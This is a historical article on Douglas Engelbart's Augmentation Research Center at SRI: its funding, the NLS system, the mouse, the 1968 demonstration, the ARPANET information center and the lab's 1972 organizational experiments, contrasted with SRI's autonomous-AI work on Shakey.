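# Engelbart's Augmentation Research Center at SRI, and augmentation versus artificial intelligence

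## Two research programs at one institute

The Augmentation Research Center (ARC) was a computer laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. The engineer Douglas Engelbart built it up from 1963 and led it until 1976. It aimed at augmentation, which meant raising the ability of a person or a group to understand and solve complex problems through tools, language, methods and training together. The staff wrote a system called NLS (oN-Line System) and did their daily work in it. They also invented the computer mouse. The Online Archive of California, which catalogs the laboratory's papers, credits NLS with pioneering hypertext (text whose parts link to one another) and with being the first to have many features of later personal computers and the World Wide Web. ARC is best known for Engelbart's public demonstration of NLS in San Francisco in December 1968.

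Another group at SRI was working toward autonomous AI, a machine that perceives, reasons and acts toward a goal without a person directing each step. The group's best-known product was a mobile robot named Shakey. The Computer History Museum describes an early fork in the road between the AI researchers, who wanted to create a second intelligence on computers, and Engelbart, who wanted to strengthen human intelligence. In the late 1950s, though, researchers on both sides were colleagues in the same run-down buildings, and the Defense Department later funded both programs.

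### An institute that lived on contracts

Stanford University and a group of industrialists had founded SRI about ten years before Engelbart arrived, to do research that would help industry in the western United States. Stanford's trustees appointed SRI's board, but the two institutions had little other connection. Engelbart explained in the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987) that each division drew up its own budget for planning and then had to sell enough research projects to cover it. A researcher who won a contract got an account number, and could borrow a machinist, a programmer or an editor for two months and charge the time to it. When the money ran out, the borrowed person went "on overhead," meaning SRI paid their salary until another project needed them.

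This arrangement made room for unusual ideas. *A Heritage of Innovation*, SRI's own history, says that the preferences of individual researchers set the institute's areas of work. Engelbart liked the arrangement for a more practical reason. From SRI he could approach almost any sponsor in the world, while a junior professor had to please an established discipline and a company engineer had to win over one management. But contracts often ran for only a year or so, and a program between sponsors depended on the patience of its managers, who had their own budgets to meet.

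### Batch, interactive and time-shared computing

In 1957 people normally used computers in batch mode. A programmer punched a program and its data onto cards, handed the deck to an operator and came back later for a printout. Fixing a mistake meant repeating the process. Computers were scarce and very expensive, so their owners kept them busy even though this made programmers wait.

In interactive use, by contrast, a person types commands at a keyboard and the computer responds to each one at once. This is convenient for the person, but it leaves an expensive processor idle whenever they stop to think. Time-sharing reduces this waste by switching one computer among several users so quickly that each can work as if alone.

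Much of this seemed pointless at the time. In the Smithsonian's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994), Engelbart said the founder of computer science at Stanford had remarked that he would not know what to do with a response faster than twenty minutes. Other colleagues laughed at the idea of using a whole computer to edit text. Engelbart answered that editing was only the start, because once someone was working at the machine all day, it could help with everything else that person did.

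### How Engelbart came to SRI

Engelbart grew up near Portland, Oregon, and learned electronics as a Navy radar technician. In the Philippines in 1945 he read "As We May Think," an essay in which the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk that would store a person's papers and link them together. He recalled in Stanford's *Douglas Engelbart* (1986) that the essay had thrilled him, but he made no plans based on it at the time. He finished his engineering degree and took a job maintaining electrical equipment at the Ames aeronautical laboratory in California, which later became part of NASA.

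In December 1950 Engelbart became engaged. Driving to work soon afterward, at 25, he realized that marriage was the last goal he had left. He decided to choose a career by how much good it could do for mankind, so long as it paid a living wage. A campaign against some great problem might fail, or it might succeed and do harm. He had read of places where workers had beaten malaria, the population had then grown, and people had gone hungry on eroding soil. He therefore had to estimate both the chance that a campaign would succeed and the chance that its success would help, and both looked low.

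He concluded that problems were becoming both more complex and more urgent, faster than people's ability to cope was growing, and that improving that ability would help with all the other campaigns. By his account, the rest followed within hours. He pictured himself at a large screen full of symbols, working the computer with knobs and keys, while colleagues at similar stations shared the same machine. He had never seen a working computer, but radar had taught him that electronics could draw anything on a screen. He told the Smithsonian that the search took three or four months and that he made his commitment in February or March 1951, though the 1986 interview makes it sound like a single flash of insight.

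Engelbart spent most of the next six years looking for a place that would let him act on it. He went to graduate school at Berkeley because a group there was building a computer, but it was still unfinished when he left. The professors had no interest in a machine that manipulated symbols for a person at a screen, so he earned his doctorate on gas-filled electronic components. Hewlett-Packard offered him terms he liked, but when he telephoned to check that the company meant to go into digital technology, he heard that there was no chance of it. He started a firm to exploit his patents, and its backers hired SRI, at his suggestion, to evaluate the work. SRI's team correctly concluded that transistors would overtake it. When he offered to teach computer design at Stanford, the dean replied that computing was a service activity with no planned place in the engineering curriculum.

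SRI hired Engelbart in September 1957, after a wait of about three months. Someone he had talked to there had advised him to keep quiet about augmentation if he wanted the job. The institute was finishing ERMA, a huge bookkeeping computer for the Bank of America, and the day after he arrived people were discussing layoffs. He worked on magnetic computer components, earning a dozen patents in two years, and by 1959 he had enough standing to begin work on augmentation.

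### The first sponsors

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research began funding Engelbart in March 1961, according to project records in SRI's *Innovations in Computing*, though he remembered the money starting in 1959. SRI put a little over $10,000 of its own funds into an exploratory study in 1960, and a proposal went to the Air Force that December. The first contract was for $26,924, which SRI had to match, and a second year followed at about the same rate. The Air Force program was tiny and tended to fund long shots, including a man who simulated the clustering of gnats. One of Engelbart's friends warned him that he sounded like all the other charlatans to anyone who did not know him well.

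The money paid for time to think but not for equipment. Engelbart first looked for an existing field that would accept him. A specialist in information retrieval, which means finding documents in large collections, told him he was only giving that subject fancy names. He also approached the AI researchers around Allen Newell at the RAND Corporation, and came away thinking they expected sufficiently smart machines to make special tools for people unnecessary. Barnes (1997) recounts in *Douglas Carl Engelbart* that a RAND report on research management then helped him. According to the report, someone starting a new discipline will get nowhere inside the frameworks of the old ones and has to build a new one. Engelbart tried to do this in his October 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect: A Conceptual Framework*.

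A well-funded sponsor appeared in the same month. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had recruited the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to open an Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). Licklider had already argued in print for a close partnership between people and computers, and Engelbart was, in his own words, "standing at the door" with the report and a proposal. Barnes describes IPTO's purpose as funding more capable, flexible, intelligent and interactive computer systems. That purpose included both augmentation and AI, and the office supported both.

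ARPA's first contract with Engelbart's project was worth $195,000 and ran from February 1963. Licklider required SRI to work on the Q-32, a large military computer that he was paying the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica to turn into a time-sharing machine. The time-sharing system did not exist yet. SRI's programmer wrote code in Menlo Park and traveled south to test it. Once the system ran, it offered time-sharing for a couple of hours a day and crashed repeatedly.

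SRI then acquired a small computer, the CDC 160A, and connected it to Santa Monica by telephone line. The computer cost more than $100,000 and had about 8,000 twelve-bit words of memory, or some 12 kilobytes. The link worked imperfectly, and it could not support Engelbart's strategy of bootstrapping, in which a group builds tools, uses them in its own daily work, and so gets better at building the next ones. The group needed a machine within reach all day to work this way.

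Meanwhile Engelbart had lost control of the project. His manager, Roy Amara, put John Wensley in charge of the ARPA work, gave Engelbart a new title with no clear meaning, and suggested that he would be good at writing proposals. Engelbart could talk to the project's staff only when Amara was in the room. One quarrel that year was over how to delete a word. Wensley had users type "DELETE WORD" in full because abbreviations had been tried in programming languages and had not worked. Engelbart wanted "D" and "W." He said the abbreviations had failed because those systems gave the user no feedback, whereas a person at a screen sees at once what a command has done.

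This is Engelbart's account, given more than twenty years later and with evident pain. SRI's history is kinder to the managers. It blames the trouble partly on their lack of vision and partly on Engelbart's inability to explain what he was trying to do, and it notes that SRI funded him throughout, with about $120,000 of its own money between 1960 and 1965. Amara and Wensley were also following the sponsor's stated preference for the remote machine. Wensley was a reasonable choice on paper, with years of computing experience, and he later took a leading part in SRI's design of a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft. Both accounts can be true. A manager who sells research by contract has to show the client something definite, and in March 1964 Licklider wrote to Amara that further money would depend on SRI demonstrating what it was doing.

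As Engelbart remembered it, Licklider was by then offering only enough money for Engelbart and one or two others, though he now agreed that the group should have its own computer. SRI's managers told Engelbart he could go ahead if he paid for the machine out of the grant, which was too small. Then he got a call from Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA headquarters to whom he had given his report months earlier. Taylor had found money for computer research at NASA's Langley center and required that part of it go to SRI. Engelbart remembered the sum as $80,000; the contract, from June 1964, was for $85,626. With what was left of the ARPA money, the contract let him start again, this time on a computer in his own building. The project NASA paid for, a comparison of devices for pointing at things on a screen, produced the mouse.

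Taylor's support mattered more than the amount suggests, because he soon moved to ARPA and in 1966 became head of IPTO. There he bought Engelbart's group its own time-sharing computer. ARPA then funded the group steadily for years, and its staff eventually passed forty. ARC has no single founding date. Engelbart's daughter Christina Engelbart, in *A Lifetime Pursuit*, counts from the 1963 funding. According to SRI's history, the group became the Augmented Human Intellect Research Center in 1969, but Engelbart and his engineer William English had already used that name in their 1968 paper *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*. By 1971 the group was called the Augmentation Research Center.

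### The group down the hall

Charles Rosen, a physicist, came to SRI within a few months of Engelbart. The two had met before, when General Electric was trying to recruit Engelbart, and they became good friends. They worked about fifty yards apart, in the one-story wings of a former wartime hospital.

Rosen's interest in AI began with the perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt devised at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory as a rough model of nerve cells. Each unit in a perceptron receives several signals of different strengths, adds them up, and fires if the total passes a threshold. After each trial, a rule adjusts the units according to how they contributed to the result, so the machine improves with experience without anyone having to program the solution. Rosen wanted to build one and found a sponsor. Engelbart called this the first AI work at SRI.

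Nils Nilsson, who became a leading figure in artificial intelligence, joined SRI in 1961. According to his *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center* (1984), Rosen had by then organized an Applied Physics Laboratory and taken up "learning machines" and "self-organizing systems." Rosen first proposed a mobile automaton in 1963, according to the Computer History Museum, and the Defense Department paid for the resulting robot, Shakey. SRI (2026) dates its Artificial Intelligence Center to 1966, the year work on Shakey began. But Nilsson wrote in 1984 that the center had survived for twenty-five years, which puts the start of the work nearer 1959 and makes the two programs almost the same age.

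Ideas also passed between the two programs. A central idea in Engelbart's framework was that a computer's memory could hold the structure of a person's concepts, with all their cross-connections, as a line of text on paper cannot. He told interviewers at Stanford that this idea had grown partly out of an early introduction to AI.

### Timeline to 1977

The last entry follows Christina Engelbart; SRI puts the sale at the beginning of 1978.

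| Year | Augmentation | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Engelbart joins SRI | Rosen joins SRI |
| 1961 | First Air Force contract begins | Nilsson joins SRI |
| 1962 | Engelbart completes his report; Licklider arrives at ARPA | |
| 1963 | ARPA funding begins | Rosen proposes a mobile automaton |
| 1964 | NASA funding begins | |
| 1966 | Taylor becomes head of IPTO | The AI Center opens and work on Shakey begins |
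| 1968 | Engelbart demonstrates NLS in San Francisco | |
| 1969 | ARC becomes the second site on the ARPANET | |
| 1972 | | Work on Shakey ends |
| 1976 | SRI removes Engelbart as head of ARC | |
| 1977 | SRI sells the commercial rights to NLS to the company Tymshare | |

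## The case for augmentation and the system shown in 1968

### The argument of the 1962 report

Engelbart worked out most of the reasoning behind NLS before he had a computer to try it on. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) used augmentation to mean helping people understand or solve complex problems faster or better, or make headway on problems that had seemed insoluble. He had in mind diplomats, executives, scientists, lawyers and designers, whose problems might last twenty minutes or twenty years. He wanted "a way of life" rather than clever tricks for particular situations. Hunches and trial and error would have a place in it alongside formal methods and electronics.

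Engelbart's first illustration was an architect designing a building on a hillside. The architect sits at a screen about three feet on a side, makes all the design decisions, and enters the floor, walls and fittings with a pointer and a small keyboard. The computer, which Engelbart called the architect's "clerk," redraws the building from any angle and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

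Engelbart then asked how people manage complex problems at all, given how little anyone can take in or do in a single step. An American adult in 1962 could drive through traffic or call a committee meeting. Someone with the same brain and hands, from a society without cars or committees, could not do so until somebody had taught them step by step. Engelbart put the difference down to four "augmentation means":

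- **Artifacts** are physical objects, including those that people use to handle symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- **Language** is the set of concepts into which a person divides the world, together with the symbols for those concepts.
- **Methodology** covers the methods and strategies by which a person organizes work on a problem.
- **Training** brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they are useful.

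Engelbart wanted to improve what he called the H-LAM/T system, a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained. A new computer changes only the artifacts. He expected the large gains to come from redesigning the language and methods to go with it, and from training people to use them. He at first refused the phrase "intelligence amplifier," coined by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, because nobody's native intelligence would rise. He accepted it after deciding that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system.

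Engelbart thought an H-LAM/T system contained a hierarchy of processes, each built from smaller ones. Writing a memo involves planning it, developing the material, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Composing on paper involves forming letters, which involves moving the fingers. Writing the memo may itself be one step in changing a policy. At every level, an "executive" process has to choose the steps and put them in order, and Engelbart located methodology in these processes.

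Many higher processes share the same lower ones, so a small change to a lower process can affect many higher ones. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy any passage the user swept it over. The machine would save retyping, and a writer who can easily assemble a new draft can also put thoughts down in any order and sort them out later. Writers can then keep more complicated notes, which support more complicated ways of working. Anyone who has moved from a typewriter to a word processor has made a version of this change. The example is the most persuasive part of the report, although the machine did not exist in 1962.

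Engelbart gave less support for other premises. He stated as a fact, without figures, that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population and output. He also thought it unlikely that intelligence was the limit on people's effectiveness. He called it a "basic hypothesis" that people could design better structures of concepts than the ones they had inherited. He did argue for going ahead without a theory of how the mind works. He pointed out that schools produce understanding without one, by learning from experience which lessons succeed.

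### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart connected this argument to computers through a "neo-Whorfian" hypothesis that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads directly affect how both their language and their capability for intellectual work evolve. The name refers to the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who had argued that the structure of a language limits the world view of the culture that uses it.

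Engelbart placed the hypothesis in a four-stage history of human thought. At first people thought in concepts without symbols, as we still do when we let a door swing shut and suddenly picture the person behind us carrying hot coffee. Then they gave concepts symbols, so a shepherd could remember the number 27 instead of what each sheep looked like. Later they drew the symbols in sand and on paper. In the fourth stage, which he wanted to begin, a computer would store, move and transform symbols in front of a person's eyes.

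Engelbart anticipated the obvious objection that speakers will find an easier expression for any concept they need often. He answered that English had changed far less since Shakespeare than daily life had, so the language people had inherited was probably not the best one for their problems. He had less support for the influence of pencils and computers than for that of language, and he assumed the neo-Whorfian hypothesis "for the sake of discussion" while he looked for a simple way to explore it.

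Making writing easier would have required new equipment, so Engelbart and his colleagues made it harder by fastening a pencil to a brick. They used it to write the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

| Method | Time to write the sentence |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds |
| Pencil and brick | 65 seconds |
| Pencil and brick, in large letters | 42 seconds |

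The brick more than tripled the time handwriting took. Larger letters recovered some of the speed but used more paper, and an untrained arm tired after writing the passage twice. Engelbart asked what civilization would have been like if no easier writing tool had existed. He supposed that governments and merchants would probably have kept their records in a very different form, and that society would have developed differently as a result. The effort of writing out a long argument would also have discouraged people from experimenting with new ideas. In a later talk, which Roach (2024) quotes in *Writing Bricks*, he called it "only a matter of happenstance" that human bodies and tools allow people to write as fast as they do.

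This is thin evidence for the hypothesis. The timings show that a brick slows writing. Engelbart had to imagine a history to get from slower writing to a different way of thinking, and he claimed only a little intuitive support from it. The timings also show that the typewriter was nearly three times as fast as the pencil, which is close to the pencil's advantage over the brick. If speed were what mattered, typewriters should have changed people's thinking about as much as bricks would have, and there had been decades to notice by 1962. The imaginary copying typewriter is a better argument, because it would let its user rearrange ideas as well as record them quickly.

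Engelbart (1963) left the brick example out of this part of the argument in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a published version of the report. He also described the four stages as "not necessarily historical" and told readers not to treat the framework as a collection of facts.

### Bootstrapping and its cost

Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first. Programs are unambiguous enough for a computer to help with, and they can be judged simply by whether they work. The choice also suited bootstrapping, since an augmentation laboratory would have to write many programs itself. He expected the gains to compound, because better ways of handling symbols would help people form better concepts, and those concepts would let them devise ways of handling symbols that had been beyond them.

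Engelbart had earlier recommended a careful scientific method from the start, with specially trained subjects trying each new tool under controlled conditions. He withdrew that advice in the 1962 report and proposed letting four to six energetic people work freely on improving their own programming. He wrote that any progress would be visible without sophisticated measurement, and that if no gain was obvious after a year or so, it would be time to add more science. He still wanted enough method to tell when something had improved and which of two innovations was worth more, and he suggested that part of the group monitor the work as a whole.

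This was a reasonable way to begin, because a group that has just started cannot know which features deserve a long trial, and Engelbart expected some of his first ideas to look obsolete once the tools had improved. But the arrangement became permanent. In *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart and English stated that the research group was also the subject group. The same people designed the tools, trained themselves in them, worked with them all day and judged the results. No comparison group did similar work with ordinary equipment, so if the laboratory produced software quickly, the cause could have been NLS, talent, enthusiasm, or direct access to a computer when most programmers were waiting for printouts.

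Some benefits of the system were clear without a comparison group. The laboratory used its own system to prepare *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1967), and once a word was in the computer, nobody typed it again through all the drafts and the final masters for printing. This saved a lot of labor. Engelbart had set out to improve reasoning, but it is much harder to say whether the report was also better reasoned.

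Bootstrapping also shaped the system around the people who built it. Engelbart and English acknowledged that its details would reflect the needs of a team developing computer systems, and hoped people in other fields could adopt all or part of it.

### How NLS worked

By late 1968 the laboratory had twelve consoles, ten of them normally in staff offices, all connected to one SDS 940 time-sharing computer. The computer had about 65,000 words of memory, or 200 kilobytes, and a disk that held 96 million characters. Good displays were expensive, so the engineers kept small five-inch screens in a central location, pointed a television camera at each one, and sent the picture to a monitor in the user's office. The screen, camera and monitor for each console cost about $5,500. This arrangement also made it easy to add a colleague's face to the picture.

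NLS held text as an outline of "statements", each of which could be a heading, a sentence or a whole paragraph. Each statement had a number that gave its place, so 3E4 was the fourth item under 3E. A writer could also refer from one statement to any other, so a file could hold connections that cut across the outline. A reference could use the target's number, but numbers changed when somebody rearranged the file, so it was safer to name the target by putting its first word in parentheses and refer to that name. A reader could then select the name in the text and jump to the statement.

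The system could display the same text in many forms, depending on three settings. One of these, the level setting, controlled how deep into the outline the display went. The table shows a condensed piece of the 1968 paper, which Engelbart and English wrote in numbered statements, at two level settings.

| Statement | Text | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3E | File modification | Shown | Shown |
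| 3E1 | A command joins an operation to a type of text | Hidden | Shown |
| 3E1A | Operations: delete, insert, replace, move, copy | Hidden | Hidden |
| 3E2 | Users can join statements or split them | Hidden | Shown |
| 3F | File output | Shown | Shown |
| 3F1 | Files can go to a printer, typewriter or paper tape | Hidden | Shown |

At level 2 the reader sees two headings. At level 3 the main points appear beneath them, and the setting "ALL" would add 3E1A. The truncation setting controlled how many lines of each statement appeared, so a setting of 1 showed only the first line of each. The content setting kept only the statements that matched a pattern. With the level at "ALL," a search for "printer" would leave only 3F1 on the screen. Patterns could be more complex, such as "memory" within four words of "allocation." A skilled user might change the level and truncation several times within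 a few seconds.

Engelbart and English reported that people disliked reading numbered, indented text at first and then came to prefer it to ordinary print. Bootstrapping makes this finding hard to interpret, because the evidence was the experience of a laboratory that wrote all its documents this way.

Editing commands usually took the first letter of each word. To delete a word, the user went through four steps:

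1. Type D. The word "Delete" appears at the top of the screen, often followed by the type of text from an earlier command.
2. Type W. The top of the screen now reads "Delete Word," and the tracking spot takes the form of an upward arrow, which means that the user can select something.
3. Use the mouse to put the spot on any character of the word, and select it. The computer underlines the selection so that the user can check it.
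4. Press the "command accept" key. The word disappears.

NLS then stayed in "Delete Word," so deleting another word took only the last two steps. At every stage, NLS gave the user the feedback Engelbart had called for in his quarrel with Wensley.

The laboratory's programmers could change these commands from inside NLS. They described each command, with its keystrokes and screen messages, in a language called Control Metalanguage, and a translator program turned the description into a working version of the system. A programmer who disliked how a command behaved could often fix it by editing a few statements and running the translator. Bootstrapping worked much as Engelbart had planned in this case, since the programmers could improve NLS more easily by using it.

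The group had also begun to use the system in meetings. Six displays in the middle of a square table showed the same view to as many as twenty people. One person controlled the system, and the others could use mice to move a large arrow around the screen to point things out.

### The mouse and the handset

The mouse had two wheels on its underside. Moving it across a table turned the wheels and changed two voltages, which the computer converted into the horizontal and vertical position of the tracking spot. English built the first prototype in 1964, according to SRI's *The computer mouse and interactive computing*, and the patent named Engelbart as the inventor. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* dates the invention to 1963.

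Unlike most of NLS, the mouse went through a comparative test. *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation* (English, Engelbart and Berman, 1967) reports average pointing times and error rates for the mouse, a light pen pointed at the screen itself, the Grafacon tablet, and two joysticks, one controlling the cursor's position and the other its speed.

The mouse was the fastest device in the earlier experiments, but Card, English and Burr (1978) noted that the experimenters had not reported how much their measurements varied, so a reader cannot tell whether the mouse's lead was larger than the ordinary variation between trials. The experimenters also had not studied the effect of the distance to the target. Card and colleagues compared the mouse with a joystick and two sets of keys, and the mouse was again faster, with fewer errors.

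English and colleagues gave less weight to speed and accuracy than to the other work the hand had to do and how easily it could reach and take control of the device. By the following year, Engelbart and English summarized the experiments more simply, as showing that the mouse was better than a light pen or a joystick. The original conclusion is closer to the 1962 framework, in which a tool has value only as part of a larger process.

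The handset, which the user worked with the other hand, is another example. It had five keys, which the user pressed in combinations, like chords on a piano. Five keys allow 31 combinations, and the letters A to Z corresponded to the binary numbers from 1 to 26. D is the fourth letter, and 4 in binary is 00100, so the user pressed only the middle key. W is the 23rd, or 10111, so the user pressed four keys at once. A user could enter "DW" with one hand while moving the mouse toward the word with the other.

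Typing on the handset was slower than typing on a keyboard, but it saved people from moving a hand between the keyboard and the mouse for every short command. For more than about ten characters, they usually went back to the keyboard. Engelbart and English estimated that the handset became worthwhile after about five hours of practice. That is very little for the people Engelbart was designing for, who would use the system every working day, but a lot to ask of someone who hasn't yet decided whether they want the system.

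### The demonstration of December 9, 1968

Engelbart and English presented their work at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. The date is December 9 in the conference proceedings but December 8 on their title slide. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future* puts the audience at 1,000.

*Doug's 1968 Demo* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes how the demonstration was staged. Engelbart sat at a console beside and below a screen 22 feet wide and 18 feet high. Behind the scenes, English coordinated the crew who ran the cameras, switches and mixers. Headsets connected six key people, some in the hall and some at the laboratory in Menlo Park, and a video link carried pictures between the two places. The Ames laboratory, Engelbart's former employer, lent the projector. The furniture company Herman Miller made the console, and Stewart Brand of the Portola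 Institute helped with the cameras and the staging.

Engelbart began by editing text and switching between views of it. He showed a map of his route home from work on which the labels were links. An overhead camera showed his hands on the mouse, keyboard and handset while he explained the commands. Several colleagues then took part:

- Don Andrews joined him by video, with both men sharing the same screen.
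- Jeff Rulifson went through the software, moving around its code and bug reports in NLS.
- Bill Paxton worked with Engelbart on a shared screen and demonstrated how to find information, both when the user knows where it is and when the user does not.

Engelbart also mentioned two projects still to come, ARPA's computer network and an information center for its users.

The demonstration showed that a complicated system worked live, over a link that could have failed. It was weaker evidence for augmentation. Everyone at the controls had helped build NLS or had used it for a long time, so the audience could not see how well a newcomer would learn to use it. They also could not see whether it led to better solutions to hard problems.

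People in the hall had seen little like the 1968 demonstration, which was later named the "Mother of All Demos." Engelbart remembered that they responded with wonder, but that not much followed from it.

Charles Irby did follow it up. Years later, introducing Engelbart's talk *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, he recalled cornering English, telling him the work was "really nifty," and offering to help. English invited him to come by. When Irby went the next week, the personnel department told him there were no openings. He said he would sit there until English came to talk to him, and English did. Irby got a job and worked with Engelbart at SRI for seven years.

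## The ARPANET node and the closing of the center

### A network for sharing computers

By 1966 most of the large computer science centers that ARPA funded had time-sharing machines, but each machine ran in isolation. A center that wanted another's software had to have it sent across the country on magnetic tape (Bardini and Friedewald, *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, 2002). Robert Taylor, at IPTO, had grown tired of keeping a different terminal in his Pentagon office for each small network he used. He proposed a single network, the ARPANET, through which a user at any site could run programs on another site's computer. Centers could then specialize. In SRI's example, anyone with a graphics problem would log in to the University of Utah, so other centers would not have to buy the memory for their own graphics programs.

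The researchers who ran those centers did not much want to share their machines. When Taylor raised the idea in 1966, even Engelbart wondered why anyone would want to. In April 1967 Taylor and Larry Roberts, whom he had recruited to build the network, told ARPA's contractors at a meeting in Ann Arbor that they were going ahead. The network would need an office to keep track of what was on it, and the other contractors were reluctant to run one, probably in part because it did not sound like research. Engelbart volunteered his laboratory to run this office, the Network Information Center (NIC), and his staff were unhappy when he told them.

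The offer gave ARPA an extra reason to connect ARC early, and ARC became the second site, after Leonard Kleinrock's laboratory at UCLA. In early October 1969 ARC received its IMP, a small computer that linked a site's own machine to the network. On October 29 Charley Kline at UCLA tried to log in to the SRI computer, with Bill Duvall of Engelbart's laboratory at the other end. According to the Computer History Museum (2009), Kline typed "LOGIN" at about nine in the evening, but the SRI machine crashed after the letters "LO" arrived. The connection was working by 10:30. SRI puts the first attempt at 10:30 and success within an hour, and UCLA Alumni's *A Crash into the Future* gives the intended message as only "log."

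The University of California, Santa Barbara and the University of Utah joined the network before the end of the year. ARC soon used the Utah connection while replacing its SDS 940 with a larger computer, the PDP-10. Utah already had a PDP-10 on the network, so ARC's programmers wrote the new version of NLS on the old machine in Menlo Park, sent it to Utah, and tested it there without leaving their workstations. The link failed often, but Engelbart thought the move to the new computer had taken remarkably little time and partly credited the network.

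### The next circle of users

Engelbart wanted the NIC for the next stage of bootstrapping. Like ARC's own programmers, the network's users were computer professionals, but their skills and needs varied more. He hoped they would come to the NIC for information and start using NLS to work together, and that some would join the research on augmentation. Their use of it would also test NLS on people who had not built it.

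ARPA gave Engelbart no specific instructions. When he asked the other contractors what they wanted, some saw little need for a NIC, while others wanted it to lead in setting conventions for the whole network. He decided to offer access to NLS over the network and a library that would collect and index documents, mail out copies and answer questions by telephone. The NIC went online in late 1971.

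ARC built the Journal for the online service. Engelbart and his student Dave Evans hoped it would do for a team what scientific journals do for a discipline. A user could submit anything from a one-sentence note to a long report. The system numbered each entry, stored it permanently in a form nobody could alter, and indexed it by author and keyword. Later entries could link to any passage in it, so a reader could follow a discussion back to its beginning.

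Engelbart at first planned to let people choose which messages to record. He expected them to record too few, so he ruled that the Journal would keep everything. One person could never bring himself to submit a memo because it would be kept forever. Another, whom Engelbart valued highly, objected so strongly that the rule may have hastened his departure. After a year or so nearly everyone at ARC used the Journal routinely, and it grew to more than 30,000 entries in five years. Bardini and Friedewald found that it worked well for sharing half-formed ideas, but they doubted that it ever became the planning tool its designers intended. It also preserved the laboratory's quarrels, and much of the evidence about ARC's decline comes from it.

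NLS mail was part of the same system. A sender needed only the recipient's name and could send a whole document. Delivery was easy because every NLS user logged in to the same computer, so the system only had to direct the recipient to the stored document. Engelbart therefore saw no need for programs that carried messages between computers. But the ARPANET connected people who already had their own computers, and other programmers soon gave them simple mail programs. These did much less than NLS, but people could use them without adopting a new way of working, and NLS mail never caught on across the network. Engelbart later visited Xerox, where people showed him electronic mail as a new invention, although it lacked features that NLS had had since 1970.

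### A research system as a public service

Richard Watson, who set the NIC's early direction, saw the trouble soon after the NIC opened. In a January 1972 memo, he reported that ARC and the NIC were "somewhat of a joke" at a meeting of the Network Working Group, the researchers who designed the network's protocols. People kept asking him why he had gone to work there.

On October 26, 1973, Watson set out the causes in a longer memo. NLS had not been designed for many of the NIC's jobs, and it lacked the polish a public service needs. The researchers kept changing it while the NIC's users depended on it. Because the NIC had to work through NLS, its staff tended to see users' needs in NLS terms and sometimes misjudged them. When the NIC's priorities conflicted with ARC's broader goals, the NIC often had to wait. Watson also blamed ARPA, which had offered little or no guidance about what it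 wanted and at what cost, and had no procedure for telling the NIC when a new site joined the network. By then, two or three other groups were offering overlapping information services.

Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the NIC, replied the same day. She wrote that ARC treated the NIC as a "foster child" and that colleagues saw its staff as nuisances who used up the computer. She wanted the staff to have equal standing, and argued that sharing and finding information on a network could be a new field of research.

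These memos are the best evidence about what went wrong, because Watson and Feinler dealt with the problem every day, still believed in Engelbart's larger aim, and were writing before anyone knew the outcome. Engelbart himself said that the ARPANET grew so fast that the NIC had to cut back the services he had planned. His explanation is compatible with the memos but leaves out the effect of his own priorities.

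Engelbart went further into service work in 1974, when ARC began selling subscriptions to NLS. Tymshare, a time-sharing company in Cupertino, ran the computer under contract, and most of the clients were government offices that connected through the ARPANET. ARC sent out trainers and gave up its own fast displays so that its staff would have to use the same remote service as the clients. In *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems*, Engelbart (1978) admitted that providing a service might look strange for a research institute. He argued that the hardest problems of augmentation lay in people and organizations, and that he could study them only if many people did their everyday work on a reliable system.

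This was a sound reason to want outside users, but it did not make NLS more stable. SRI's history suggests that constant change was perhaps the main reason sponsors left. Government agencies could not adapt NLS to their work, or their work to NLS, and it kept changing while they tried. IBM, however, evaluated NLS for the Air Force as a tool for programmers and concluded that it could improve productivity and reliability, though Engelbart gave no figure for the improvement when he cited the study.

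### The experiments of 1972

Engelbart also tried to change how his staff worked together. In January 1972 he launched the Personal and Organizational Development Activity, or PODAC. It divided the staff into four groups called PODs, each with a mixture of ages, sexes and jobs, and required everyone to attend a weekly meeting of at least two hours. Engelbart had been to encounter groups and thought they had helped him understand himself.

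The PODs first discussed child-rearing, hippies and philosophies of life, then Engelbart. The notes of one early meeting record a complaint that he "goes off in a corner and hatches ideas" and gives the staff too little say in setting goals. Several people felt that ARC was turning from research to service. Some PODs considered the experiment a great success and others wanted to end it. By July Walter Bass, who chaired the committee in charge, was writing that he and his colleagues had no idea what was going on. Gus Matzorkis, an outside consultant, found that relations between Engelbart and his staff dominated the laboratory more than such relations do in most workplaces. PODAC ended in September, when Matzorkis's report went into the Journal.

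By then one POD had discovered Erhard Seminars Training, or est, a commercial self-improvement course that borrowed from Zen and Scientology. Bass attended and came back enthusiastic. Engelbart offered to pay half the cost for any staff member who wanted to go, and he later sat on est's board for a time.

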